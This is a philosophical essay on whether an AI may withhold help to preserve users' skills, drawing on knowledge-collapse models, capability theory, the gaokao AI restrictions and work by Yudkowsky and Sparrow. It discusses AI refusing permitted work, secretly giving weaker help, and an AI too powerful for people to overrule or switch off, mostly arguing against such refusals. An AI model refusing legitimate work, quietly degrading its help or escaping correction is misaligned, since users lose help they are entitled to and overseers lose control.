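In the example so far, nobody else depends on the woman's finances. If other people depended on her competence, an AI could have a reason to refuse to help her for their sake rather than her own. Refusing for that reason wouldn't be paternalistic on Gerald Dworkin's definition, and even Mill, who thought society may restrain adults only to prevent harm to others, would have to consider that reason.

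People rely on each other's competence more than they notice. Passengers need a pilot who can land when the autopilot fails, and defendants need jurors who can follow the evidence. Even reading household paperwork can help strangers. An insurer is less likely to slip in an unfair charge if some customers read their bills, and someone who works out why her pension has fallen short will probably tell her colleagues. But each of these benefits is small, and very little of it goes to the reader.

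### What people ask for and what they would vote for

Suppose, with invented figures, that a town has 1,000 residents and that staying competent with money takes each of them 40 hours of practice a year. Each person who practises gives every resident, including herself, a benefit worth 0.1 hours. How well off each resident is then depends on how many others practise.

| Her choice | Her net hours if all the others practise | Her net hours if all the others delegate |
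|---|---|---|
| She practises | 60 | −39.9 |
| She delegates | 99.9 | 0 |

She gains 39.9 hours by delegating, whatever the others do. The same is true of everyone, so if they all delegate they end up with nothing, although each would be 60 hours better off if they all practised. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, because people get it whether or not they helped produce it.

A thousand people could ask their AIs to take over the paperwork and also vote for a rule that makes everyone practise. They each decide what to ask for given what the others are doing, but they vote on what everyone should do, so their requests don't prove that nobody wants the rule.

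They also might not all vote for it. If the woman is slow with figures and loathes them, practice might be as bad for her as losing 120 hours. She would then be 20 hours worse off under the rule than if everyone delegated. Her practice is worth only 100 hours to the whole town, so making her do it would be a waste.

The figures also show why an AI shouldn't enforce the rule on its own. If it refuses one user while everyone else delegates, the others gain 99.9 hours between them and she loses 39.9. The total goes up, but she alone is worse off. Under a rule that binds all 1,000, she also benefits from the others' compliance. This is a reason to leave such requirements to a body that can bind everyone and has to answer to them.

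### How accurate advice could shrink shared knowledge

For most household paperwork, 0.1 hours is probably much too high. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, offer a model of where a larger benefit might come from and how AI could destroy it. They make four main assumptions:

- A good decision needs both general knowledge, which everyone can share, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. To invest well, the woman has to know what a bond is and how soon she will need the money. Knowing her own circumstances is useless without the general knowledge.
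- When people make an effort to learn about their own case, they produce a little general knowledge as a by-product. They ignore this when deciding how hard to try, because one person's contribution is negligible.
- AI gives people advice about their own circumstances and adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so people have to keep renewing it.

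Better advice makes people's own effort less worthwhile, so they put in less. This doesn't harm them at first, since they get good advice without the work. But they also contribute less to general knowledge. The next generation starts with less of that knowledge, which makes studying one's own case less rewarding, so people try even less.

In symbols, let *X* be the precision of general knowledge now, *C* what everyone's effort adds to it, and *d* the uncertainty that a changing world brings in each period. The precision in the next period, *X*′, is given by

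1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *C*) + *d*

Suppose *d* is 1, so that precision can never exceed 1. If *X* is 0.5 and people add 0.5 in each period, knowledge stays constant. If AI advice halves what they add, *X* falls to 0.43 in the next period and eventually settles at about 0.39. Knowledge would collapse only if people kept reducing their effort as it declined.

Whether they do so depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. In the basic model, the dividing line is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1 per cent fall in the reward for a little more effort cuts effort by about 4 per cent. When *X* is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, the effort people choose therefore falls faster than the effort needed, and a small stock of knowledge dwindles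 to nothing.

Below 4, knowledge settles at a single positive level, which more accurate AI lowers. Above 4, there can be a tipping point, and a society that starts below it loses all its knowledge. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses whatever its starting level.

An elasticity of 4 is very high. Economists usually find that pay affects working hours far less than that, though learning may be different. The dividing line also depends on details of the model, and moves from 4 to 8 if, for instance, people's contribution to general knowledge falls only with the square root of their effort.

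Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured how human effort responds to AI, although the danger of collapse depends on it. They expect the response to vary a lot between fields, since doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect. The best evidence they find for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company wikis, in which case the knowledge still exists but is harder for outsiders to find.

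They also dispute the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, an objection that has become hard to reject. AI systems now produce much general knowledge themselves, including protein structures and mathematical proofs. They can also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so the same human effort adds more to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version of their model in which AI generates some general knowledge without human effort. General knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it. So total collapse looks unlikely, but a gradual loss in some fields remains possible.

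### Limiting how good the advice may be

In the model, people are best off with moderately accurate AI. Improving the advice helps at first, but the benefit of each improvement shrinks while the harm from lost general knowledge grows. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who adds random noise to the advice. If general knowledge has run low, the regulator first suppresses all advice until people have rebuilt that knowledge, then permanently caps the advice's accuracy at the level where people are best off.

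MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the centre that issued the paper, describes this two-phase policy as generally necessary. But according to the paper itself, a society that still has plenty of general knowledge can skip the moratorium, and one whose AI is less accurate than the best level needs no cap. A moratorium also doesn't always work, because knowledge may already have fallen too far to recover even without AI.

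Adding noise to advice is a way of withholding help by deliberately doing worse work, which seemed the worst kind of withholding when an AI did it secretly to one person. A publicly known cap passed by a legislature doesn't deceive anyone, but it still means that a patient gets a worse treatment recommendation than the machine could have given her, so that other people will keep studying medicine. She could reasonably ask why she should bear that burden.

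The model can't be used to answer her, because it scores policies by average welfare over an unlimited future. No finite period affects that average, so the model gives no weight to the people who live through the moratorium, even if it lasts for decades.

The cap would also be easy to get wrong. Where a tipping point exists and the community is very large, the best accuracy is more than 80 per cent of the accuracy that causes complete collapse. A regulator who aimed for the best level and overshot by a quarter would cause the collapse the cap was meant to prevent. Nobody can currently measure either level to within a quarter, or say what a single number for "accuracy" would mean for an assistant that handles tasks as different as tax returns and travel plans.

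Kallel and El Louadi think the policy is politically hopeless as well, since no company wants to make its product worse and countries would have to enforce the cap together. They allow that limits might work within particular professions. They prefer another of the model's remedies, getting more out of the effort people do make. Acemoglu and colleagues show that better sharing of human knowledge always raises long-run welfare in their basic model. Professional bodies, universities and open collections of solved problems all help people share knowledge. A government worried about knowledge collapse ought to start with these, because none of them requires an AI to refuse anyone help.

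### Paying some people to stay skilled

A town can get the pension expertise it needs from only some of its 1,000 members. Suppose ten specialists, each working 2,000 hours a year, could provide the same benefits as everybody's practice. Their work would take 20,000 hours, or 20 for each member. Everyone would then be 80 hours better off than if nobody practised, compared with 60 under the rule that makes everyone practise, and the woman who hates figures would not have to practise at all.

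In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, everyone learns for the same private reason, so everyone stops when AI removes it. Robbins replies in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real societies contain people whose main work is to maintain knowledge and pass it on. The title refers to an anthropological theory that the experience and labour of women past childbearing age helped younger relatives survive. An experienced surgeon who trains others has a similar role. AI advice about a single case doesn't remove her reason for working, because she works for her apprentices and her reputation. Robbins suggests creating jobs in medicine, law, engineering and education for senior people who check and correct what AI produces.

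Mathematically, such experts resemble the AI-generated knowledge in the extended model, because they add knowledge however little effort everyone else makes. Robbins is right that this removes the resting point at zero, but a few experts might sustain only a little knowledge, so a society would have to pay for enough of them. It would also have to train their successors, who can't become experts if AI does all the work beginners used to learn from.

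This is still a much smaller demand than making everybody practise, and it falls on people who chose the profession. It seems sufficient for most of what the woman wants to delegate, since a well-staffed consumer watchdog, for example, can catch more unfair charges than a thousand reluctant amateurs can.

Paying specialists doesn't work where the benefit depends on many people being competent. A country can't pay a small group to vote well on everyone else's behalf, the way it pays auditors to examine its banks. Jurors have to weigh a witness's evidence themselves. And people who can't judge anything for themselves can't tell whether the specialists they pay are any good.

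### Which capacities qualify

Philosophers have long argued over which abilities a society should secure for its members. Much of the debate uses the *capability approach*, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed. A capability in this sense is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as to take part in politics or be well nourished.

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that governments should secure for everyone up to some minimum level. They include practical reason, control over one's political and material environment, and the use of the senses, imagination and thought, which she says requires an adequate education. The list clearly covers reading, basic mathematics and planning one's life, and handling money is close to it.

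But Nussbaum's capabilities differ somewhat from capacities, which people can exercise without the AI. A capability depends on circumstances as well as skill, so a woman with a reliable assistant may well be capable of managing her money even if she couldn't do it alone. Nussbaum also wants governments to give adults opportunities they are free not to use, just as someone with plenty of food may choose to fast. On this view, the state should make sure the woman can learn about pensions, but she may decline.

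In *Capability Paternalism* (2014), Rutger Claassen finds a difficulty with this. Some capabilities survive only if people use them, so a government that must preserve the opportunity may have to make people take it. Claassen worries that such exceptions could spread until little is left of the rule. How far they spread depends on how many capabilities are on the list, how high the minimum is, and whether people remain responsible for losing a capability through their own choices. AI makes his worry more pressing because it lets people stop using far more of their abilities than before. The best protection is a short list with a low minimum. People can also often regain a lost skill, so a government could preserve the opportunity by offering classes.

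Sen objects to any fixed list of capabilities drawn up by theorists. He thinks people should decide which capabilities matter, and how much, through public discussion, and should be able to revise the answer as circumstances change. That seems especially sensible here, since someone writing a list in 2015 would hardly have anticipated what people now hand over to machines. But people discussing the question need some idea of what counts as a good reason for including a capacity.

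Elizabeth Anderson argues in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that people are entitled to the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and to function as equal citizens. Being bad at cards doesn't make anyone oppressed, so society needn't do anything about it. By this test, people aren't entitled to the ability to fill in a tax form, but they probably are entitled to the ability to read, follow a public argument, judge evidence and recognise when a relative or lender is exploiting them.

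Anderson's test fits the argument about harm to others better than a general account of the good life does, because it concerns how people relate to one another. But it doesn't by itself justify compulsion. Like Nussbaum, she describes what society owes its members, and people can decline what others owe them. To require competence, a public body must also show that others lose something when a person declines it and that specialists can't make up the loss.

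Two recent proposals apply this kind of thinking to AI. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, distinguishes particular skills such as hunting, basket-weaving and coding, which people can often lose harmlessly, from core human capacities. These include thinking and acting wisely, caring for others, creating things, and persisting when something is difficult. Ferdman argues that one person's loss of these capacities can also harm others, because people acquire them slowly from mentors who have and value them. If enough people stop exercising a capacity, the rest have nobody to learn from and see less reason to try.

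That is a good argument for keeping some practice alive in a society. Ferdman's list is harder to base law on, because it rests on a perfectionist theory of the good life. One item on it, persisting through difficulty, is also so broad that almost any chore, such as filing a tax return, would exercise it.

A 2026 conference paper, *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, proposes a narrower list of what people should avoid losing: general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime, skills needed for democratic decision-making, and skills that AI can't simulate, such as moral thinking and making decisions based on values. On this view, pocket calculators are fine, but there is something wrong with asking a language model whom to date or letting it write one's first academic essay.

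The democratic skills are the strongest candidates for a public requirement, since other citizens have to live with the results. General decision-making is mostly the person's own business, unless she decides things for others. The last category is odd because people are less likely to succeed in handing over something AI can't do at all. It could also shrink each time AI improves, but whether a society needs its members to think morally shouldn't depend on what the latest model can do.

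The paper gives four arguments, based on unhealthy dependence, the possibility of an electromagnetic pulse, the value of autonomy and the right to an open future. The pulse is a vivid example of machines failing, and it supports keeping some people able to run essential services by hand. But it gives the woman little reason to practise online banking, because a pulse that destroyed her AI would probably destroy the bank's computers too. Joel Feinberg, who distinguished the senses of autonomy, described the right to an open future as a right of children. It fits them best, because an adult who closes off an option is using the freedom that the right was meant to preserve.

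### Children, pilots and exam candidates

Governments already protect some abilities that machines could make unnecessary. Since January 2024, California has required its schools to teach cursive or joined italic handwriting at suitable points in the first six grades. The law applies to schools, so children may still type at home and adults don't have to write by hand.

Few people depend on others being able to write cursive, so the case for the handwriting law rests mainly on what is good for the children. That reason is easier to accept for an eight-year-old, whose wishes are still forming and who can't know which abilities she'll want later. If a school may teach her to write, it may also tell its AI tutor to give her hints instead of finished essays. A similar law for adults would need a much better reason.

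Pilots are the clearest case of adults whose competence others need. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, because errors in manual flying had increased. It later issued further guidance on the subject, including a circular in 2022. Airlines aren't legally required to follow this guidance, but separate federal regulations do require airline pilots to train in flying by hand, including at low speed and during instrument arrivals.

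Passengers have not agreed to let a pilot's skills fade, and they cannot test those skills before boarding. Pilots chose the job, are paid for their training and may leave. These facts justify requirements that nobody could impose on the woman. Requiring pilots to practise by hand when it is safe is also better than capping accuracy, because the autopilot gets no worse and remains available when they need it.

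Licensing bodies could ask something similar of doctors. A hospital's AI might show its findings only after the doctor had examined the scan and written down her own. The doctor would get practice and the patient would still get both opinions. Only experiments could show whether that is enough practice, and the Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason for doubt.

The restrictions on AI during the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, come closest to an order to withhold AI help from the public. *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026), drawing on an earlier press report, says that users who sent images to Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao, during the June 2025 exam received a message that the function was unavailable during exam hours. Kimi, DeepSeek and Doubao, three other common assistants, had related arrangements.

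The companies blocked this help again during the 2026 exam, for which 12.9 million people registered, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). On the first morning, outside a school in Shenzhen, the newspaper reporters 伍 and 霍 sent assistants a picture of a mock paper (*高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, 2026). On one phone, Doubao replied that the function was closed to keep the exam fair and would reopen after each session. On another, it replied only that the picture was unacceptable and the upload had failed. Once the exam had begun, Yuanbao, Qianwen and DeepSeek also declined to help.

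This seems to have been more an arrangement among companies than a legal ban. The radio commentary *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”，技术首先要守护公平！* (张, 林 and 张, 2026) calls it an industry consensus and says that the companies had not blocked AI entirely. Shan reports that shortly before the exam, Baidu's relevant department had not yet received notice of restrictions on some of its assistant's functions. That wording suggests that companies may have expected instructions, so the government's role remains unclear.

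The restriction was meant to prevent cheating, not to make candidates keep up their mathematics, though universities and employers do rely on the exam to show what people can do alone. It also affected people who weren't taking the exam, such as a parent who wanted help with a younger child's homework that morning. They lost one function for a few hours, and the clearer of Doubao's two messages gave the reason and the time it would return. This is a reasonable model for a short, open restriction with a definite purpose, but a poor precedent for refusing to do an adult's paperwork year after year.

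### Private adults and the majority's idea of a good life

Governments require competence from private adults whose activities put others at risk. Someone who wants to drive must pass a test, even if she would rather not learn the rules of the road. But the requirement applies only to people who do the activity. A person who never drives doesn't need to know how to park, and if a car could safely drive itself everywhere, there would be little reason to test its passengers.

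Similarly, while the woman handles only her own money, a public body has no good reason to make her learn accounting. If she becomes treasurer of a housing association, the residents depend on her, and they or the law may require that she can read the association's accounts. She can avoid the requirement by not taking the post.

Voting is a harder case, because everyone has a stake in how others vote and nobody should have to give up the right. Making that right conditional on competence would be dangerous. Some American states once required voters to pass literacy tests, and officials used these to keep Black citizens from voting. An AI that refused to summarise a party's programme, in order to make people read it themselves, could have a similar but milder effect, since those with the least time would be the least likely to read it. Governments do better to build civic skills by teaching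 them at school, paying for adult classes and supporting good public sources of information.

A majority might also use talk of public goods to impose its own idea of a good life. In the earlier example of the town of 1,000, suppose only 0.03 of the 0.1 hours is protection against fraud and bad advice, and the other 0.07 is the pleasure people take in having self-reliant neighbours. If everyone practises, each member gives up 40 hours and gets 30 hours of protection. The rule then leaves everyone 10 hours worse off, unless we count the pleasure.

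There is good reason not to count the pleasure people take in their neighbours' competence. Ronald Dworkin called preferences about how other people live "external preferences" and argued that counting them can deny those people equal concern. If the pleasure of seeing neighbours do their own accounts justified requiring them to, a majority's pleasure in seeing its neighbours at church could justify compulsory worship. So a public requirement should make sense even to someone who thinks competence has no value in itself. Requiring pilots to train easily meets this standard, but requiring every adult to do her own budget does not, unless someone can identify the people her ignorance harms.

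In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that AI could scale up nudges, ways of presenting choices that steer people without removing any option, from gentle paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism". Societies learn partly because individuals try different things and reach their own conclusions, and steering everyone from the centre would interfere with that. This counts against a national list of skills that every assistant must make its users practise. It also gives some support to widespread competence, because people who can't judge anything for themselves contribute little to that learning.

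The objection means that a public body has to show a real harm to others, choose the mildest rule that would prevent it, and make exceptions for people who would find the rule unusually hard. It doesn't rule out every requirement. All laws impose on someone who disagrees with them, and a person who thinks flying by hand is a waste of time must still train in it if she wants to fly an airliner.

A public body could also let people pay instead of practising. In the original version of the town, the woman for whom practice takes 120 hours could compensate her neighbours for the 99.9 hours of benefit they lose when she delegates, and still be better off than if she had to practise. Unlike the tax on drink that Mill opposed, this payment is meant to make up for a loss to others, not to make her choice harder. For ordinary paperwork that loss is probably tiny, so her share of a consumer watchdog's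 budget would more than cover it.

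## Whether the AI or its developer may decide

A legislature that wanted to keep people competent would act slowly and would have to write much the same rule for everyone. The woman's AI might notice that she was losing touch with her finances years before any survey showed a national decline in financial skill. It could also make an exception for her if she found figures unusually hard. And it may not share the majority's tastes, such as enjoying having self-reliant neighbours.

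These advantages are real, but they mostly help the AI find things out. It can tell her what it has noticed and let her decide what to do. Anyone defending a refusal has to show that the AI's judgement should still replace hers after she has heard the warning.

### Acting on what people would want

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He would have a very powerful AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is for box B, and he doesn't think that handing Fred box A counts as helping.

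A helper could tell Fred where the diamond is or just give him box B. Yudkowsky also mentions letting Fred make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. That would be a small way to keep Fred capable, though Yudkowsky only lists it as an option.

He measures how far an AI has gone beyond a person's actual decision by how hard it would be to explain the result to her. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard it explained. At a medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance she couldn't understand the result at all. The woman has already heard the forecast and still wants the work done, so a short extrapolation leaves her decision the same. To justify refusing, the AI would have to claim that years of financial education would make her glad it had refused.

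Yudkowsky's method handles such claims better than ordinary hypothetical agreement. The AI would work from a detailed model of her mind and from her own wishes about what kind of person to be, so a designer couldn't just give the imaginary woman a love of independence. But her verdict would still depend partly on luck, such as whether anyone ever defrauded her. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability *spread*, and when there is too much of it, he wants a young AI to leave the question open instead of guessing.

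Yudkowsky also thinks that between human beings, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling. He is less strict about a powerful AI. He imagines a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred angrily insists. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred. This is a serious objection to always warning people and then doing as they say, but it concerns a wish that kills the person who makes it, and doing someone's tax return is far less dangerous.

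The proposal is also about humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky suggests that it should produce a small set of background rules that people can learn and understand, and that it shouldn't "optimize every detail of individual lives". He guesses that people would want the AI to give civilisation emergency first aid, not to do humanity's work for it. He deliberately leaves such guesses out of the AI's starting instructions, since people might turn out to want something else. But if he is right, the AI might ensure that anyone can relearn a skill they have given up, but would have little reason to make one woman do her accounts.

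Extrapolation doesn't remove the danger of majority prejudice either. Yudkowsky would give more weight to strong and consistent wishes, so 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent. But he admits that 80 per cent might still vote to disenfranchise the other 20. He won't write a list of inalienable rights into the AI to prevent this, because he doesn't trust himself to get the list right.

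### Power that depends on goodwill

Even an AI that judged everyone's wishes correctly would have great power over people. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) objects to that power itself, using the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. On Pettit's account, one party *dominates* another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the party interfering to follow people's own judgment of their interests. A master who never gives his slave an order still dominates the slave, because he could give one at any time.

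Sparrow argues that even a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would be a dictator. Power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can effectively contest it, and a superintelligent AI could presumably defeat any attempt to do so. Even if such an AI never wanted to harm anyone, he thinks people would be free only if it *couldn't* act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build in such a limit.

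Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist. He also imagines a future in which a decadent humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. He thinks it would be better if an AI could overrule people and stop the attack. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone can still stop them for the right reasons.

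Luck is persuasive about the aliens, but his example is about harm to others, and the woman's paperwork harms nobody else. He compares the AI to a parent, whose power over a child may be justified, but accepts that the comparison doesn't apply to adults. He also quotes Pettit's view that someone who interferes according to his own interpretation of your interests, and discounts your interpretation, is an "exemplar of domination".

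Whether the power to withhold help is domination depends on what other help is available, and so does the seriousness of a refusal. If the woman keeps her own records and can choose among four unrelated assistants, each has little power over her, about as much as a baker has over his customers in a town with ten bakeries.

Suppose one system handles enquiries for her bank, the tax office and her insurer, and also runs her phone. If it refuses to help, nobody else can do the work, so she has good reason to avoid displeasing it. She might pretend to be interested in pension funds so that it keeps paying her bills. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. She would fail it even if the system had never refused her anything.

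Most real cases will fall in between. She may have several assistants to choose from, but only one may have five years of her records, or all of them may run on the same model. Domination comes in degrees on Pettit's account, and it grows as her alternatives become fewer or harder to reach.

The more an AI does for someone, the more it could hurt her by stopping. A defender of withholding could argue that the AI should therefore keep her competent, to limit its own power over her. But an AI that refuses to help at its own discretion is using that power. It could reduce the power without using it by giving her complete, portable records. With today's assistants, the power also belongs mostly to the developer, which can change a model's behaviour for everyone overnight.

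### Why people restrict one another's choices

A power to overrule people would be less worrying if those who held it were good at judging when to use it. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested how ordinary people use one. In a laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants acted as "Choice Architects", who decided which options later participants, the "Choosers", could have. Each option combined a payment that day with another six months later, and taking more money early always meant getting less in total. This was one of the menus:

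| Paid that day | Paid after six months | Architects who removed the option |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €15 | 6% |
| €3 | €10 | 9% |
| €5 | €1 | 32% |

The design gave Architects few reasons to remove an option other than a wish to protect the Chooser. Removing one didn't affect their pay. They didn't need to do it to make their views known, because they could write the Chooser a message or mark an option as inadvisable. It also couldn't spare the Chooser the effort of deciding or the strain of resisting temptation, because each Chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available.

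Across the main menus, Architects removed the least patient option 33 per cent of the time. About 45 per cent of them consistently required a minimum level of patience, while 38 per cent never removed anything. In 65 per cent of the cases where they restricted a menu, they said the restricted menu was better for the Chooser. Ambuehl and colleagues therefore conclude that most of these restrictions were sincerely paternalistic.

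Ambuehl and colleagues then looked at how the Architects decided what was good for others. The Architects did not intervene less when every payment came a week later, which suggests they weren't trying to protect people from the pull of immediate cash. They took some account of the Choosers' own views, and were stricter with people who said they were impatient and regretted it than with people who were impatient and happy. But Architects who were patient with their own money also imposed more patience on others. Ambuehl and colleagues call this *ideals-projective paternalism*, in which people push others towards the ideals they hold for themselves.

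Architects also wrongly assumed that other people's choices would resemble their own. Patient Architects set stricter limits than impatient ones, yet both groups expected to overrule people about equally often. Similarly, Architects who drank less were more supportive of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

The participants in this experiment were not writing rules for an AI, and the stakes were a few euros rather than a lifetime of paperwork. But AI developers seem at least as likely to make the same mistake. They have usually enjoyed mastering difficult things, and may find it hard to believe that someone could understand her pension and be no happier for it. The projection could also go the other way. An engineer who leaves all his own paperwork to software might not notice what other people lose by doing the same.

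Developers know more about their users than the Architects knew about the Choosers, which should help. But even when the Architects knew what a Chooser was like, many would not tolerate very impatient choices. An AI trained on people's judgements could also learn those people's ideals, so it may be less free of prejudice than it first seemed.

A mistaken AI would also affect far more people than a mistaken adviser. Suppose 1,000 advisers each have a 1 in 20 chance of adopting a bad policy about which clients to refuse. About 50 will adopt one, and their clients can compare notes with clients of the other 950. If one AI with the same 1 in 20 chance replaces all the advisers, the average number of people treated badly stays the same. But if the AI adopts a bad policy, it affects every client, and none of them can learn of a better policy from another adviser's clients. A developer could correct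 the mistake with a single update if someone noticed it.

### What developers gain, and whom they ask

A company that sells an assistant by subscription profits when its customers can't manage without it. Developers therefore usually have a reason to help too much, and are unlikely to protect people's capacities. But a company could also have its assistant refuse work to save computing costs or avoid lawsuits, and say that it wants its customers to learn.

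*Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) builds a formal theory of paternalism on the earlier experiment and allows the restrictor to be self-interested. In general, Choosers' mistakes make freedom of choice less attractive to the restrictor. But the restrictor can gain from a mistake that pushes a Chooser towards the option the restrictor prefers. An assistant's developer could gain in this way if the woman overestimated how much she needed the product, and would then have little reason to correct her.

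OpenAI says in its Model Spec that it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on its site that does the user no good. Outsiders can't confirm this from the document alone. Publishing the rules still helps, because people can use them to tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". When the coding assistant Cursor told a programmer to write his own code, its users had to guess whether the refusal was intended.

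Sparrow is suspicious of researchers' motives too. He thinks many people who write about friendly AI favour an idea of freedom that ignores unequal power, partly because they are funded by organisations that already have great power over their users. That doesn't refute their arguments, but it is one more reason to ask people outside the industry.

Some developers have started to seek public input on how their models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, cites a growing consensus that developers shouldn't be the only ones to decide this. It describes a way of collecting principles from a chosen population and training a model on them.

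For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible replies to each and explaining the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

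OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, either on principle or because they weren't feasible. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that an earlier pilot study of similar size also led to some modifications.

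So the public had some influence, but OpenAI chose the prompts and made the final decisions, and it says that changes to its highest-ranking rules are less likely to be adopted. It also never checked the final proposals with the participants. The method suits questions about offensive content better than questions about lost skills. Someone who compares four replies to one request for help with a tax form can say which is most useful today, but can't see how ten years of such replies would affect their skills. OpenAI notes that people judged the replies in isolation, without weighing trade-offs such as emotional reliance. To learn what people think about withholding help, a developer would have to describe the long-run effects and give participants time to discuss them.

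### Limits on a power to withhold

If people nevertheless allow an AI to withhold help in some cases, they could limit this power in several ways. These limits differ in what they would do for the woman and in how well they would constrain an AI far more capable than any human.

| Limit | What it gives the woman | Whether it holds against a far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | She knows the AI is holding back and can look elsewhere | She will notice an open refusal, but perhaps never secretly weaker work |
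| Reasons | She can correct a factual mistake | People may not be able to tell a good reason from a persuasive one |
| Appeal | Someone else can decide that she should get the help | Only if that body can make the AI comply, or provide the help itself |
| A right to leave | She can take her records to another helper | As long as an independent helper exists |
| Expiry | The power ends unless people renew it | Only if people control something the AI needs in order to continue |
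| A list of capacities set by people | The AI can't decide by itself that she must learn bookkeeping | People can spot open refusals outside the list, but not hidden ones |

Against an ordinary company, the right to leave is probably a user's most valuable right, because she can use it without proving that anyone has treated her wrongly. But it requires more than being able to cancel. Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centres of oversight for AI, and the arrangements they consider include audits, dispute resolution, and systems that can work together. Switching assistants becomes realistic if they can read each other's records.

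Appeals take time, and a ruling that comes after a tax deadline doesn't help the person filing, so the AI should do the work while the appeal is pending. Having the public list the cases where the AI may withhold help guards against a developer's private ideals, but the list can reflect the majority's ideals instead. It should therefore be short and expire unless the public renews it.

Yudkowsky would leave out the requirement to give reasons. He guesses that an AI acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because people should work out their own philosophy. Withholding reasons may be sensible for an AI that sets a few background rules for a whole civilisation. But if an AI refuses to do one woman's tax return and won't say why, she can't correct a mistake behind the refusal, such as the AI confusing her with her sister.

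Enforcement is the harder problem. Sparrow says that a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that the government must justify itself and that citizens who aren't convinced can check its power and, in the last resort, overthrow it. A compact with an AI that nobody could overrule would lack that last resort, so people would depend on the AI choosing to disclose every refusal, hear every appeal and give up its power on the agreed date.

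Most of Yudkowsky's safeguards apply before the AI starts. The programmers may switch it off but not steer it, and they might appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. After that, the programmers have no special role. Yudkowsky intends the AI to change its rules if people object, or predictably would object later. If this worked, it could protect people very well, but by Sparrow's standard people would still depend on the AI's willingness to listen.

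People can enforce a limit on the AI only if they control something it doesn't, such as a second supplier that runs on a different model or records that the AI can't alter. An AI powerful enough to take over its rivals could remove these too, so people would have to set such limits before any system became that powerful. They would also need people who can still do the work. If nobody can read a set of accounts without the AI, an appeals body can't tell whether the AI's refusal was reasonable, and no one can take over if the AI stops. This strengthens the case for paying some specialists to stay in practice, but it doesn't require the woman to do her own tax return.
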